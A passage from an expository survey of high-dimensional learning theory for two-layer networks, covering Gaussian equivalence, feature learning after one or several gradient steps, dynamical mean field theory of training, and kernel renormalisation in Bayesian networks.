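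Each phase needs a central limit theorem for the scores. The standard tool for random features no longer applies, because the features vary too steeply with the input when $p$ is of order $d^2$. The fourth moment theorem of Nualart and Peccati replaces it. If a polynomial of Gaussian variables has mean 0 and variance 1, and all its terms have the same Hermite degree, then it is close to Gaussian exactly when its fourth moment is close to 3. Its distance from Gaussian is at most a constant times the square root of the fourth moment's excess over 3. For the spread-out quadratic target, this bound is of order $1/\sqrt d$.

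The theorem turns Gaussianity into conditions on the output weights $a_j$. For the first phase it is enough that no weight is much larger than $d^{-1/4}$, a mild requirement when a typical weight is about $1/d$. The second phase requires the largest eigenvalue, in absolute value, of

$$\sum_{j=1}^p a_j\,w_jw_j^\top$$

to vanish outside the label's directions. This is the spread-out condition of the quadratic example, now for the weights that the network has learned, and it must hold in all directions at once. Wen and colleagues establish it by deleting one direction from all inputs and all first-layer weights, refitting the output weights, and comparing the two fits. They do this uniformly over every possible direction. Trying to prove all the conditions in a single pass would have been much harder, which is why they introduced the intermediate model.

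A further complication is that the features have some very large eigenvalues, one of order $d^2$ from the constant $\mu_0$ and $d$ more from the linear part. The proof has to show that the fitted weights do not lean on these directions. Partly for this reason the theorem has narrow assumptions:

- the activation is a polynomial, and its linear coefficient $\mu_1$ shrinks slowly as $d$ grows, though not so fast that the network stops learning linear functions;
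- the training loss is convex with three bounded derivatives, which covers the logistic loss and, with small changes to the proof, the squared loss;
- the ridge penalty may shrink with $d$, but only slowly;
- in classification, the labels contain some noise;
- for the test error, the test loss is smooth and the training loss has a minimum amount of curvature, which the logistic loss has only after a slight modification.

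The four-way experiment does not satisfy these assumptions, because the ReLU is not a polynomial and has a fixed $\mu_1$, and neither the hinge loss nor the 0-1 loss is smooth. The experiment therefore supports the conditional model only numerically. The failure of the Gaussian model is less in doubt, because the quadratic example explains it without any of these assumptions.

The case of exactly zero penalty is also open. Saeed and Montanari's argument for interpolation requires features whose tails are no heavier than Gaussian, but quadratic features have heavier tails.

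### Higher powers of the dimension

When $n$ and $p$ are of order $d^k$ with $k>2$, a correct surrogate must keep the label's quadratic and higher-degree coordinates as well as its linear ones. With $d^4$ samples, for example, the model can learn quartic functions, including the square of a quadratic. If the label depends on $f(x)^2$, where $f$ is a spread-out quadratic, the prediction then contains a multiple of $f(x)^2-1$. This is again a chi-squared component, even though $f(x)$ itself is nearly Gaussian and needed no special treatment at order $d^2$.

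Wen and colleagues expect the conditional approach to extend to all powers and leave the general principle to a companion paper. A second companion is meant to give the explicit error formulas for order $d^2$, which the December 2025 paper uses in its plots but does not derive. It lists both companions as in preparation. For ridge regression, Hu and colleagues' theorem already covers every power.

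## One gradient step on the hidden layer

A frozen hidden layer has no preferred direction, so the network needs on the order of $d^2$ samples to learn even a quadratic function of a single direction. If the target has a linear part, one gradient step on the hidden weights can find the relevant direction with a number of samples proportional to $d$.

Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, analyzed such a step in the proportional limit. They draw both layers at random, hold the output weights fixed and take one gradient step on $W$, using the squared loss on $n$ samples. Then they discard the initial output weights and fit new ones by ridge regression on $n$ fresh samples, so that the trained $W$ is independent of the regression data. This resembles pretraining a network on one dataset and fitting it to another, but it does not cover the common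 case in which both layers learn from the same data.

### Why the first gradient has nearly rank one

Write the network as $f(x)=\frac1{\sqrt p}\sum_j a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x)$, with $\mu_0=0$ and initial output weights $a_j$ of variance $1/p$. At the start its output is only about $1/\sqrt p$, so the residuals are practically the labels. With a step size $\eta$ that multiplies $\sqrt p$ times the gradient, neuron $j$ moves by

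$$\Delta w_j\approx\eta\,a_j\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,\sigma'(w_j\cdot x_i)\,x_i .$$

The average of $\sigma'$ over a standard Gaussian variable is $\mu_1$, by integration by parts. If we replace $\sigma'$ by this average, the movement becomes

$$\Delta w_j\approx\eta\,\mu_1\,a_j\,\beta,\qquad \beta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,x_i .$$

All neurons then move along the same vector $\beta$ and differ only in how far they move, so the change in $W$ is the rank-one matrix $\eta\mu_1\,a\beta^\top$. The fluctuations of $\sigma'$ around $\mu_1$ also move each neuron in a different direction. The total of these changes over all neurons is not small, but it is spread over so many directions that the largest singular value of the matrix they form is about $\eta/\sqrt p$, compared with $\eta$ for the rank-one part. Ba and colleagues proved this bound up to logarithmic factors.

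For a single-index target with direction $\xi$, the vector $\beta$ is a crude linear estimate of $\xi$. The nonlinear part of the target and the label noise are uncorrelated with $x$, so they contribute only sampling noise. Moniri, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step*, give the resulting alignment, which in the notation used so far is

$$\cos^2(\beta,\xi)\;\to\;\frac{F_1^2}{F_1^2+\frac dn\,(F_1^2+F_*^2+\tau^2)} .$$

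If half of the target's variance is linear and the labels have no noise, the cosine is 0.58 at $n=d$ and 0.91 at $n=10d$. If the target has no linear part, the cosine is zero and the step goes in a useless direction.

### Converting the step sizes

Papers scale the step size differently. Ba and colleagues and Moniri and colleagues use the $\eta$ defined above. Cui, Pesce and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step*, and Dandi, Krzakala and colleagues (2023), in *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time*, keep the factor $1/\sqrt p$ in the network but multiply the plain gradient by the step size, so their step size is $\sqrt p$ times $\eta$. A step "of order $d$" in Cui and colleagues and one "of order $p$" in Dandi and colleagues both correspond to $\eta$ of order $\sqrt p$.

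Two scalings of the step size $\eta$ matter most. When $\eta$ is constant, the largest singular value of the change in $W$ is comparable to that of $W$, but each neuron's weight vector, which has length 1, moves by only about $1/\sqrt p$. When $\eta$ is of order $\sqrt p$, each weight vector moves by an amount comparable to its length. If $\eta$ were of larger order, the change would be much larger than the initial weights.

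### Constant steps

At constant $\eta$, the updated weight matrix already has a spike if the step is large enough. Ba and colleagues proved that its largest singular value leaves the bulk when

$$\eta\,\mu_1\,\|\beta\|>(p/d)^{1/4}.$$

For a hyperbolic tangent network with $p=d$, $n=4d$ and a noiseless linear target of power 1, the threshold is $\eta\approx1.5$. At $\eta=3$, their formulas give a largest singular value of 2.5, compared with 2 for the edge of the bulk, and its singular vector has a cosine of 0.78 with $\xi$. The features develop a matching isolated eigenvalue whose eigenvector correlates with the labels. Fan and Wang had seen the same pattern after full training. Ba and colleagues conjecture that the Gaussian surrogate also predicts this eigenvalue, and their simulations are consistent with this.

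Gaussian equivalence still holds despite the spike. Ba and colleagues proved that, for odd activations and ridge regression on fresh data, the surrogate $\mu_1Wx+\mu_*z$ with the trained $W$ still gives the correct test error after any fixed number of constant-size steps. The neurons' weight vectors have barely moved, so they remain nearly orthogonal, as the proof for random weights requires. The network therefore still learns only a linear function, and its error cannot drop below $F_*^2$.

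One gradient step brings the limiting error strictly closer to that floor for every $n/d$ and $p/d$, as long as the activation and the target both have a linear part. After the step, the features vary more along $\beta$, so the ridge penalty shrinks the signal less and a narrow network can represent more of it. The improvement shrinks to zero as $p/d$ grows.

In one experiment, Ba and colleagues trained a ReLU network, which the theorem does not cover, for 50 small steps, and the predicted errors matched the observed ones early in the run. The equivalence failed with longer training. This is consistent with the theorem, which holds the number of steps fixed as $n$ grows.

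### Larger steps add spikes

Between constant $\eta$ and $\sqrt p$, the polynomial degree of what the network learns rises with the step size. Let $\kappa=\beta\cdot x/\|\beta\|$ be the coordinate of the input along the spike, a standard Gaussian variable. After the step neuron $j$ computes $\sigma(w_j\cdot x+s_j\kappa)$ with $s_j=\eta\,\mu_1a_j\|\beta\|$, which is of order $\eta/\sqrt p$. Expanding in $s_j$, and averaging each derivative of $\sigma$ over $w_j\cdot x$, gives

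$$\sigma(w_j\cdot x)+\sum_{k\ge1}c_k\,s_j^k\,\kappa^k,\qquad c_k=\frac{\mathbb E[\sigma^{(k)}(t)]}{k!},$$

where $t$ is a standard Gaussian variable. Each term adds one rank-one matrix to the features. The vector $(s_1^k,\dots,s_p^k)$ has length of order $\sqrt p\,(\eta/\sqrt p)^k$, so the $k$th term outgrows the random features once $\eta$ grows faster than $p^{(k-1)/(2k)}$. For $k=1,2,3,4$ the exponents are $0$, $\tfrac14$, $\tfrac13$ and $\tfrac38$, and they approach $\tfrac12$.

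| growth of $\eta$ | growing spikes | learnable part of the target |
|---|---|---|
| constant | none | linear |
| between $p^0$ and $p^{1/4}$ | $\kappa$ | linear |
| between $p^{1/4}$ and $p^{1/3}$ | $\kappa,\kappa^2$ | also quadratic along the spike |
| between $p^{1/3}$ and $p^{3/8}$ | $\kappa,\kappa^2,\kappa^3$ | also cubic along the spike |
| $p^{1/2}$ | no finite number suffices | non-polynomial functions along the spike |

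Moniri and colleagues proved that replacing the trained features with the untrained features plus these spikes does not change the limiting errors of ridge regression. The untrained features then have their usual Gaussian surrogate.

With one spike the whole surrogate is still linear in the input. The drop in test error relative to an untrained layer is

$$F_1^2\,\cos^2(\beta,\xi)\;\Gamma_1 ,$$

where $\Gamma_1$ does not depend on the target. The spike acts like an additional input feature on which the ridge penalty has no effect. An untrained ReLU layer with $p=d$ misses 45% of the linear signal even with unlimited data. After such a step, the spike alone can supply all of it.

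With two spikes the drop grows by

$$F_2^2\,\cos^4(\beta,\xi)\;\Gamma_2 ,$$

where $F_2^2$ is the power of the target's quadratic part and $\Gamma_2$ is another factor independent of the target. (This form absorbs a factor of 2 into $\Gamma_2$.) The fourth power appears because the correlation between the quadratic Hermite polynomials of $\kappa$ and $\xi\cdot x$ is $\cos^2(\beta,\xi)$, which enters the error squared. A number of samples proportional to $d$ now suffices for a quadratic function. The linear part remains essential, however. If $F_1=0$ both gains vanish, however strong the quadratic part is.

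The limiting errors do not depend on $\eta$ within each interval, and they jump at the boundaries. In a simulation with $n=1{,}000$, $p=500$ and $d=300$, Moniri and colleagues compared a linear target with noise of variance 1 to a noiseless target whose quadratic part had variance 1. As predicted, the errors fell together up to the exponent $\tfrac14$ and separated between $\tfrac14$ and $\tfrac13$. At $n=1{,}000$ these exponents correspond to $\eta=5.6$ and $\eta=10$, so one cannot expect sharp jumps, and Moniri and colleagues note that convergence can be slow. Their explicit test-error formulas cover at most two spikes, and the behavior exactly at the boundaries remains open.

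### Steps as large as the weights

At $\eta$ of order $\sqrt p$, each $s_j$ is of order 1 and every power of $\kappa$ counts. For this case Ba and colleagues proved an upper bound on the error instead of an exact formula. Consider the neurons that have moved by about the same amount $s$. Their random parts $w_j\cdot x$ are nearly independent, so averaging their outputs gives the function $\mathbb E_t[\sigma(t+s\kappa)]$. Let $D$ be the smallest mean squared difference between this function and the target, over all $s$. For a bounded activation, a suitable penalty and large enough $n/d$, the test error is at most

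$$10\,D+C\Big(\sqrt{D\,\frac dn}+\frac dn\Big)$$

for some constant $C$.

The error function $\operatorname{erf}$, a smooth S-shaped activation, makes $D$ zero. Averaging over the Gaussian variable gives

$$\mathbb E_t\big[\operatorname{erf}(t+s\kappa)\big]=\operatorname{erf}\!\Big(\frac{s\kappa}{\sqrt3}\Big),$$

so neurons with $s=\sqrt3$ together reproduce the target $\operatorname{erf}(\kappa)$ exactly. The test error then falls at least as fast as a constant times $d/n$. Linear regression on the inputs, and any random features model in the proportional limit, stays above $F_*^2\approx0.040$. That is only 9% of the target's variance, since the error function is mostly linear.

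Because Ba and colleagues start from random output weights, some neurons move by the right amount for any $\eta$ of order $\sqrt p$. Cui and colleagues start from equal output weights $1/\sqrt p$, so all neurons move equally and one has to tune the step. With many samples in the gradient step, $\beta$ tends to $\mu_1\xi$ and the movement is $\eta\,\mu_1^2/\sqrt p$, which equals $\sqrt3$ at

$$\eta=\frac{\sqrt{3p}}{\mu_1^2}\approx4.1\sqrt p .$$

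Cui and colleagues print a value equivalent to $\sqrt{3d}/\mu_1$ in these units, which disagrees with their own formula for the spike's strength. With the gradient step, the error can go to zero even if the ridge regression that follows uses only a fixed number of samples per input dimension.

### The spiked random features model

To get the exact error, Cui and colleagues model the trained layer as a random layer with one added direction. Neuron $j$ has the weights $w_j+r\,v$, where $v$ is the unit vector along $\beta$ and the random vectors $w_j$ have squared length $c$. If $n$ is the number of samples in the gradient step, then

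$$r=\frac{\eta}{\sqrt p}\,\mu_1\|\beta\|,\qquad c=1+\frac{\eta^2}{p}\,\frac dn\,\operatorname{Var}[\sigma'(t)]\;\mathbb E[y^2].$$

The value of $c$ exceeds 1 because of fluctuations in $\sigma'$, which are negligible for smaller steps. The model approximates these fluctuations as independent noise on each neuron.

Given $\kappa$, neuron $j$ applies the shifted activation $\sigma(\,\cdot+r\kappa)$ to a random projection of the input. One can therefore expand the shifted activation in Hermite polynomials for each value of $\kappa$ separately. The surrogate becomes

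$$\mu_0(\kappa)\,\mathbf 1+\mu_1(\kappa)\,Wx+\mu_2(\kappa)\,z,$$

with

$$\mu_0(\kappa)=\mathbb E[\sigma(t+r\kappa)],\qquad \mu_1(\kappa)=\frac1c\,\mathbb E[t\,\sigma(t+r\kappa)].$$

Here $t$ is Gaussian with variance $c$, and $\mu_2(\kappa)$ is the size of the remainder. The model keeps the spike coordinate exact and treats everything else as Gaussian. This is the same correction as in the conditional model for frozen features, except that the special direction now comes from the weights. When $r=0$, the coefficients no longer depend on $\kappa$ and the model reduces to the ordinary surrogate.

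The test error follows directly from this form. Let $\gamma=v\cdot\xi$, and let $u$ be the input's coordinate along the part of $\xi$ perpendicular to $v$. The label is then $\theta(\gamma\kappa+\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\,u)$, and the error is

$$\mathbb E\Big[\big(\theta-\mu_0(\kappa)\,m-\mu_1(\kappa)(\zeta\kappa+\psi u)\big)^2+\mu_1(\kappa)^2(q_1-\psi^2)+\mu_2(\kappa)^2q_2\Big].$$

If the output weights absorb the factor $1/\sqrt p$, $m$ is their sum and $q_2$ is their squared length. The vector $W^\top\hat a$ has components $\zeta$ along $v$ and $\psi$ along the perpendicular part of $\xi$, and $q_1$ is its squared length outside $v$. These five numbers are among the thirteen unknowns in a closed system of equations, which replaces the six equations for an untrained layer. Cui and colleagues derived the system with the replica method and have not proved it. Its predictions agreed closely with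 actual networks of hyperbolic tangent neurons trained by one large step at $d=2{,}000$. For a sine target, the trained networks had lower errors than the best linear function, while the untrained network's error stayed well above that function's error. The same calculation gives the eigenvalue distribution of the trained features.

Even with perfect alignment, the network cannot learn every function of $\kappa$. With equal initial output weights, the error cannot be lower than the mean squared distance from the target to the best combination of $\mu_0(\kappa)$ and $\kappa\,\mu_1(\kappa)$, which are two fixed curves for a given step size. If the initial output weights take $V$ different values, the neurons move by $V$ different amounts and there are generally $2V$ curves to combine. The choice of initial output weights therefore affects which functions the network can learn from one step.

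### Samples per direction

Many targets depend on several directions, and some have no linear part. Dandi and colleagues determined how many samples one step needs for such targets. Let $k$ be the lowest nonzero degree in the target's Hermite expansion. Along a relevant direction $\xi$, the expected movement of neuron $j$ contains the factor $(w_j\cdot\xi)^{k-1}$, which is about $d^{-(k-1)/2}$. The sampling noise in the same gradient has length about $\sqrt{d/n}$. The two are comparable when $n$ is of order $d^k$.

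They proved that if $n$ is smaller than $d^k$ by any fixed power of $d$, only a vanishing share of each neuron's weights lies in the relevant directions after the step. They also proved that the share stays positive when $n$ is of order $d^k$ and $\eta=\sqrt p\,d^{(k-1)/2}$. At $d=1{,}000$, the step therefore needs on the order of a thousand samples for $k=1$, a million for $k=2$ and a billion for $k=3$.

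When $k=1$, one step finds only one direction, that of the target's linear part, even if the target depends on several. Dandi and colleagues proved that with $n$ and $p$ proportional to $d$, the network then does no better than a kernel method in the perpendicular directions. The network can still be linear in those directions, with coefficients that depend on the spike coordinate. In their simulations at $d=256$, the error for the target $x_1+x_1x_2$ falls far below that of random features, because the step finds $x_1$ and the target is linear in $x_2$ for fixed $x_1$. For $x_1+x_2x_3$ the step also finds $x_1$, but this doesn't help the network learn the product $x_2x_3$.

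### Several steps and reused data

Further gradient steps can use the directions already found to find new ones. Dandi and colleagues proved this for a network of fixed width, with a polynomial activation and target and a fresh batch of order $d$ samples at every step. Each step adds the directions in which the target has a linear part once the earlier directions are held fixed. For example, the target $x_1+x_2+x_1^2-x_2^2$ equals $\sqrt2\,u+2uv$, where $u=(x_1+x_2)/\sqrt2$ and $v=(x_1-x_2)/\sqrt2$. The first step finds $u$, and for fixed $u$ the target is linear in $v$, so the second step finds $v$. If the last sign is plus instead, the target becomes $\sqrt2\,u+u^2+v^2$, and no finite number of such steps finds $v$.

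Moniri and Hassani (2026), in *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks*, treat two steps in the proportional limit, with step sizes of order $p^{\alpha_1}$ and $p^{\alpha_2}$ and both exponents below $\tfrac12$. They use a correlation loss, for which their step sizes match the units used here. The second gradient contains terms of the form

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,(\beta\cdot x_i)^k\,x_i ,$$

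and the $k$th one is large enough to change the spectrum of the weights when $k\le\alpha_2/(\tfrac12-\alpha_1)$. If $\alpha_1+\alpha_2<\tfrac12$, there is no such term beyond $k=0$ and the second step adds no new kind of direction.

Reusing the samples from the first step changes what these terms contain. On a fresh sample, $\beta\cdot x_i$ is a linear prediction computed without $y_i$. On a reused sample, $\beta$ contains $y_ix_i/n$, so $\beta\cdot x_i$ contains $(d/n)\,y_i$. The second gradient then averages the inputs multiplied by powers of their labels. For the cubic target $y=t^3-3t$ with $t=\xi\cdot x$, $y$ is uncorrelated with $t$ but $y^3$ is correlated with it, so the term with $k=2$ points partly along $\xi$. Moniri and Hassani proved this, and also proved that with fresh batches the weights never align with such a direction in two steps. In a simulation with $n=40{,}000$, $d=14{,}000$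 and $p=20{,}000$, the second singular vector of $W$ aligned with $\xi$ only when the batch was reused. These theorems concern the weights and do not give the test error.

The usual device of taking fresh data at every stage, which makes the proofs manageable, thus removes an effect that helps learning.

### Training both layers to the end

No comparable theorems exist for a whole training run. Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, study gradient descent with infinitesimal steps on both layers. They let $n$ and $d$ grow at fixed width $p$, then let $p$ grow, with $n$ proportional to the number of weights $pd$. The width is small compared with $d$, so this is not the proportional limit.

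They again use a Gaussian surrogate, this time for the training errors. For each sample, the residual $y_i-f(x_i)$ is a random function of all the weights, and they replace it with a Gaussian random function of the same mean and covariance. Dynamical mean field theory, a method from statistical physics, then reduces training to equations for a few functions of time. With a single-index target, noisy labels and small initial output weights, these equations predict three phases:

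- In a time of order 1, the network learns the target's direction, and the training and test errors fall together.
- Until a time of order $p$, the training error falls slowly while the test error stays roughly constant.
- From a time of order $p$ on, the network fits the noise. If it has enough weights, the training error goes to zero, and the test error rises to that of a kernel method with a fixed kernel.

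In the last phase the network loses the direction it had learned, which Montanari and Urbani call feature unlearning. Overfitting is delayed because the output weights must grow by a factor of order $\sqrt p$ to fit noise, and they grow slowly. Wider networks therefore start to overfit later, and the period in which one can safely stop training gets longer.

With initial output weights of order $\sqrt p$, the first phase yields only the best linear approximation. The hidden weights then move a long way, but perpendicular to $\xi$, and the test error does not change. So a large movement of the hidden weights does not prove that a network has learned useful features.

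Simulations of ordinary two-layer networks at $d=200$ agreed well with the theory. Montanari and Urbani also prove two simpler supporting results, including a lower bound on the time at which overfitting begins, but the full equations are exact only for the Gaussian version. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) makes a similar replacement for networks with a squared activation and a width proportional to $d$, using Gaussian matrices with the same covariance in place of the centred matrices $x_ix_i^\top$. Earlier work supports this replacement for the final errors, but the evidence that it holds throughout training consists of heuristic arguments and numerical experiments.

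## Fully trained Bayesian networks as rescaled kernels

Bayesian learning gives a way to describe fully trained networks without following their training. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution over all the weights, and uses the data to reweight it. With a Gaussian prior and the squared loss, the reweighted distribution, called the posterior, has a density proportional to

$$\text{prior density}\times\exp\Big(-\frac1{2T}\sum_{i=1}^n\big(y_i-f(x_i)\big)^2\Big).$$

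As the temperature $T\to0$, only networks that fit the training data exactly remain, if any exist. A trained network here is a random draw from the posterior, so all its layers have learned from the data. The theories below keep the dataset fixed and do not need Gaussian inputs. Their formulas contain the actual inputs and labels, so one can evaluate them on real images.

### The kernel of an infinitely wide network

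Take one hidden layer, $f(x)=\frac1{\sqrt p}\sum_j a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x)$, with output weights of prior variance 1. If the width grows while the dataset stays fixed, the central limit theorem makes the outputs on the training inputs jointly Gaussian under the prior. Their covariance matrix $K$ has the entries $\mathbb E_w[\sigma(w\cdot x_i)\,\sigma(w\cdot x_l)]$, which is the same kernel that random features approach at large width. Let $k$ be the vector of kernel values between a new input $x$ and the training inputs. The posterior distribution of $f(x)$ is then Gaussian with

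$$\text{mean}=k^\top(K+TI)^{-1}y,\qquad \text{variance}=K(x,x)-k^\top(K+TI)^{-1}k .$$

The mean is kernel ridge regression with penalty $T$. The expected squared error of a trained network is the squared error of this mean plus the variance. For deeper networks, applying the same average once per layer gives $K$. $K$ never depends on the labels, so the network learns no features.

### Integrating out a linear network

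At finite width, the outputs are still Gaussian once we fix the hidden weights. Their covariance is then $\hat K=\Phi^\top\Phi/p$, which fluctuates around $K$. For any vector $u$ with $n$ entries,

$$u^\top\hat K u=\frac1p\sum_{j=1}^p\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n u_i\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x_i)\Big)^2 .$$

If the activation is linear, each inner sum is exactly Gaussian with variance $u^\top Ku$. Hence $u^\top\hat Ku=q\,u^\top Ku$, where $q$ is an average of $p$ independent squared standard Gaussian variables. The distribution of $q$ is the same for every $u$, so under the prior the outputs behave like a Gaussian vector with covariance $qK$, in which the single random number $q$ replaces all the fluctuations of the $n\times n$ matrix $\hat K$.

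Under the prior, $q$ differs from 1 by only about $\sqrt{2/p}$. But the data contain $n$ labels, and when $n$ is proportional to $p$ they can pull $q$ away from 1 by a fixed amount. The posterior density of $q$ is proportional to $e^{-pS(q)/2}$, up to factors that don't matter in the limit, with

$$S(q)=q-\log q+\frac1p\log\det\Big(I+\frac{qK}{T}\Big)+\frac1p\,y^\top(qK+TI)^{-1}y .$$

Physicists call $S$ the effective action. Its first two terms come from the prior and the other two from the likelihood of the labels. As $n$ and $p$ grow, $q$ concentrates at the value that minimises $S$, and the kernel $K$ becomes $qK$. This rescaling is the simplest case of kernel renormalisation.

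At zero temperature one can solve for $q$ by hand. Write $\alpha=n/p$ and $r=y^\top K^{-1}y/n$. Setting the derivative of $S$ to zero gives $q^2-(1-\alpha)q-\alpha r=0$, so

$$q=\frac{1-\alpha+\sqrt{(1-\alpha)^2+4\alpha r}}{2}.$$

The number $r$ compares the labels with the prior. If the labels were a typical draw from the infinitely wide network, $r$ would be close to 1, and then $q=1$ at every width. Otherwise $q$ lies between 1 and $r$:

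| $\alpha=n/p$ | $q$ for $r=0.25$ | $q$ for $r=4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.83 | 1.44 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 2.77 |
| infinite | 0.25 | 4 |

The labels are most likely under a Gaussian process with kernel $qK$ when $q=r$. The kernel's scale in a finite network therefore moves toward $r$, and it gets closer in narrower networks.

Li and Sompolinsky (2020), in *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Linear Neural Networks*, solved the case of $L$ linear hidden layers. They integrate over the output weights first. This leaves an expression that depends on the hidden weights only through the prior and the kernel matrix of the last hidden layer. They then integrate over that layer's weights. The result has the same form, with the kernel of the layer below multiplied by a number. They repeat the step until only the kernel of the inputs is left. If all layers have width $p$, then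 at zero temperature the final kernel is $q^LK$ with

$$1-q=\alpha\,(1-r\,q^{-L}).$$

Adding layers here has a similar effect to narrowing the network. For $\alpha=r=0.25$, the total factor $q^L$ falls from 0.83 with one hidden layer to 0.39 with ten, and it tends to $r$ as $L$ grows.

These figures assume that every weight has prior variance 1, in units where this keeps the kernel the same size from layer to layer. With any other prior variance $v$, each layer of an infinitely wide network multiplies the kernel by $v$, so the kernel vanishes or explodes with depth. At finite width, the rescaling compensates for this as long as $v(1-\alpha)<1$, which always holds when $p<n$. When $v(1-\alpha)>1$, the variance of the predictions still grows exponentially with depth.

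Li and Sompolinsky's result is exact in the proportional limit for any inputs whose kernel matrix is invertible, which requires $n\le d$. With more samples than input dimensions, a linear network generally cannot fit the labels, and at zero temperature every network drawn from the posterior gives the ordinary least-squares prediction. Bassetti, Gherardi and colleagues (2024), in *Feature learning in finite-width Bayesian deep linear networks*, proved that describing the prior with one random number per hidden layer is exact at any finite size.

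### One nonlinear hidden layer

The derivation for one hidden layer used linearity only once, to conclude that $\sum_iu_i\,\sigma(w\cdot x_i)$ is Gaussian. In *A statistical mechanics framework for Bayesian deep neural networks*, Pacelli, Ariosto and colleagues (2022) assume that this sum is still approximately Gaussian when the activation is nonlinear. The effective action then has the same form, with the nonlinear network's kernel replacing the linear one.

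This Gaussian equivalence differs from Hu and Lu's in that it concerns a sum over the training inputs for one neuron, rather than over the neurons for one input. Pacelli and colleagues rely on a family of central limit theorems, begun by Breuer and Major in 1983, for sums of nonlinear functions of correlated Gaussian variables. These theorems hold if the correlations are weak enough and the coefficients $u_i$ vary regularly.

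The justification is informal because the calculation integrates over all vectors $u$, including some for which the sum is far from Gaussian. For example, if $u$ has a single nonzero entry, the sum is the output of one neuron on one input. Pacelli and colleagues assume that such vectors contribute negligibly and conjecture that the resulting action is exact in the limit. The formula above also requires an activation with mean zero, such as the error function. They derive a longer action for the ReLU.

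The outputs of a finite network are Gaussian variables multiplied by a random scale $\sqrt q$, and their tails are exponential, much lighter than those of a Student's t distribution. Finite networks have been linked to Student's t processes, but the Student's t form appears in the Fourier transform of the output distribution.

### What a rescaled kernel does to predictions

Replacing $K$ by $qK$ also replaces $k$ by $qk$. At zero temperature the two factors cancel in the mean and leave one factor in the variance:

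$$\text{mean}=k^\top K^{-1}y,\qquad \text{variance}=q\,\big(K(x,x)-k^\top K^{-1}k\big).$$

The average prediction of many networks drawn from the posterior is the same at every width, including infinite width. Width only changes how much the predictions of individual networks vary around this average. A narrow network has a lower expected error than a wide one exactly when $r<1$, because then $q<1$.

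Reducing the prior variance of the output weights leaves the zero-temperature mean of the predictions unchanged but shrinks their variance, eventually in proportion to the square root of the prior variance. In simulations on two image datasets, Pacelli and colleagues confirmed that this reduction lowers the error and makes it depend less on width.

At positive temperature the mean becomes

$$q\,k^\top(qK+TI)^{-1}y=k^\top\Big(K+\frac Tq\,I\Big)^{-1}y ,$$

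which is kernel ridge regression with penalty $T/q$. If $T=0.1$ and the labels pull $q$ down to 0.5, the network predicts on average like an infinitely wide one with a penalty of 0.2. So finite width can now change the mean, but only as a different choice of penalty would.

This theory predicts no peak in test error at $p=n$, unlike random-feature regression with a vanishing penalty. The value of $q$ passes smoothly through $\alpha=1$ because a network with fewer neurons than samples can still fit the data by adjusting its hidden weights. Li and Sompolinsky's simulations of ReLU networks with few inputs did show a peak that the scalar theory did not predict, where the total number of weights was close to the number of samples.

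The hidden layer learns from the labels, even though the predictions depend only on a rescaled kernel. In a linear network with one hidden layer, the posterior mean of $\hat K$ contains the extra term $yy^\top/(pq)$, which groups the training inputs by label. Each entry of this matrix is only of order $1/p$, but its single nonzero eigenvalue is of order $n/p$.

### Kernels that change shape

For a network with $D$ outputs, a $D\times D$ matrix replaces $q$ and mixes the outputs. Li and Sompolinsky showed for linear networks that one can choose combinations of the outputs that do not interact, so each follows the scalar equation with its own value of $r$. With $\alpha=1$, one hidden layer and values of $r$ of 0.25 and 4, training would halve the kernel for one combination and double it for the other. The zero-temperature mean is still unchanged, because the matrix cancels just as the scalar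 did. At positive temperature, each combination has a different effective penalty. The errors of different combinations can move in opposite directions as width changes, so the total error need not rise or fall steadily.

In a convolutional network, finite width can change even the zero-temperature mean. Such a network applies the same small filters to every patch of an image. Its kernel splits into components $K_{ij}$, which compare patch $i$ of one image with patch $j$ of another. For one hidden layer and $m$ patches, the kernel becomes

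$$\frac1m\sum_{i,j=1}^m q_{ij}\,K_{ij}.$$

At infinite width $q_{ij}$ is 1 for $i=j$ and 0 otherwise, so the network compares only patches in the same position. At finite width the labels determine the whole matrix $q_{ij}$. Training can then give more weight to informative parts of the image and compare patches in different positions, which no change of penalty could reproduce. Bassetti and colleagues proved exact finite-size formulas for linear networks with several outputs and for linear convolutional networks. With nonlinear activations, both cases again depend on an unproved Gaussian step.

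### Sampling trained networks on real images

There is no theorem for nonlinear networks, so the main evidence comes from sampling the posterior. Baglioni, Pacelli and colleagues (2024) did this in *Predictive power of a Bayesian effective action* using Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent on the loss plus the prior's penalty, with Gaussian noise added at every step. The weights visited are samples from the posterior if the noise has the right size for the temperature, the steps are small, and the run is long enough.

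The experiments used networks with one hidden layer and the error function as activation, trained on regression tasks from MNIST and greyscale CIFAR-10, with varying temperature, priors, width and number of samples. The predicted test errors agreed very well with the measured ones, apart from small deviations for narrow networks, as expected from a theory of the limit. With $n=1{,}000$, finite networks had lower errors than the infinitely wide network on MNIST and higher errors on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the curves of error against width for $T=0.03$ and $T=0.1$ crossed, as predicted. The best temperature on CIFAR-10 was above zero, so fitting the labels exactly did not minimise the test error.

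Baglioni and colleagues acknowledge that good predictions of the test error support the rescaled kernel only indirectly. Still, the theory has no parameter fitted to the measured errors, and $q$ follows from the training data alone.

### The equivalent Wishart ansatz for deep networks

In a network with several nonlinear layers, each kernel's fluctuations pass through the nonlinear layers above it. Pacelli and colleagues proposed an approximate action in which each layer's scalar appears inside the next layer's kernel map. These scalars also change the kernel's shape, except for activations such as the ReLU, whose kernel scales with its input. In *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (May 2026), Baglioni, Keup and colleagues introduced a simpler approximation, the equivalent Wishart ansatz.

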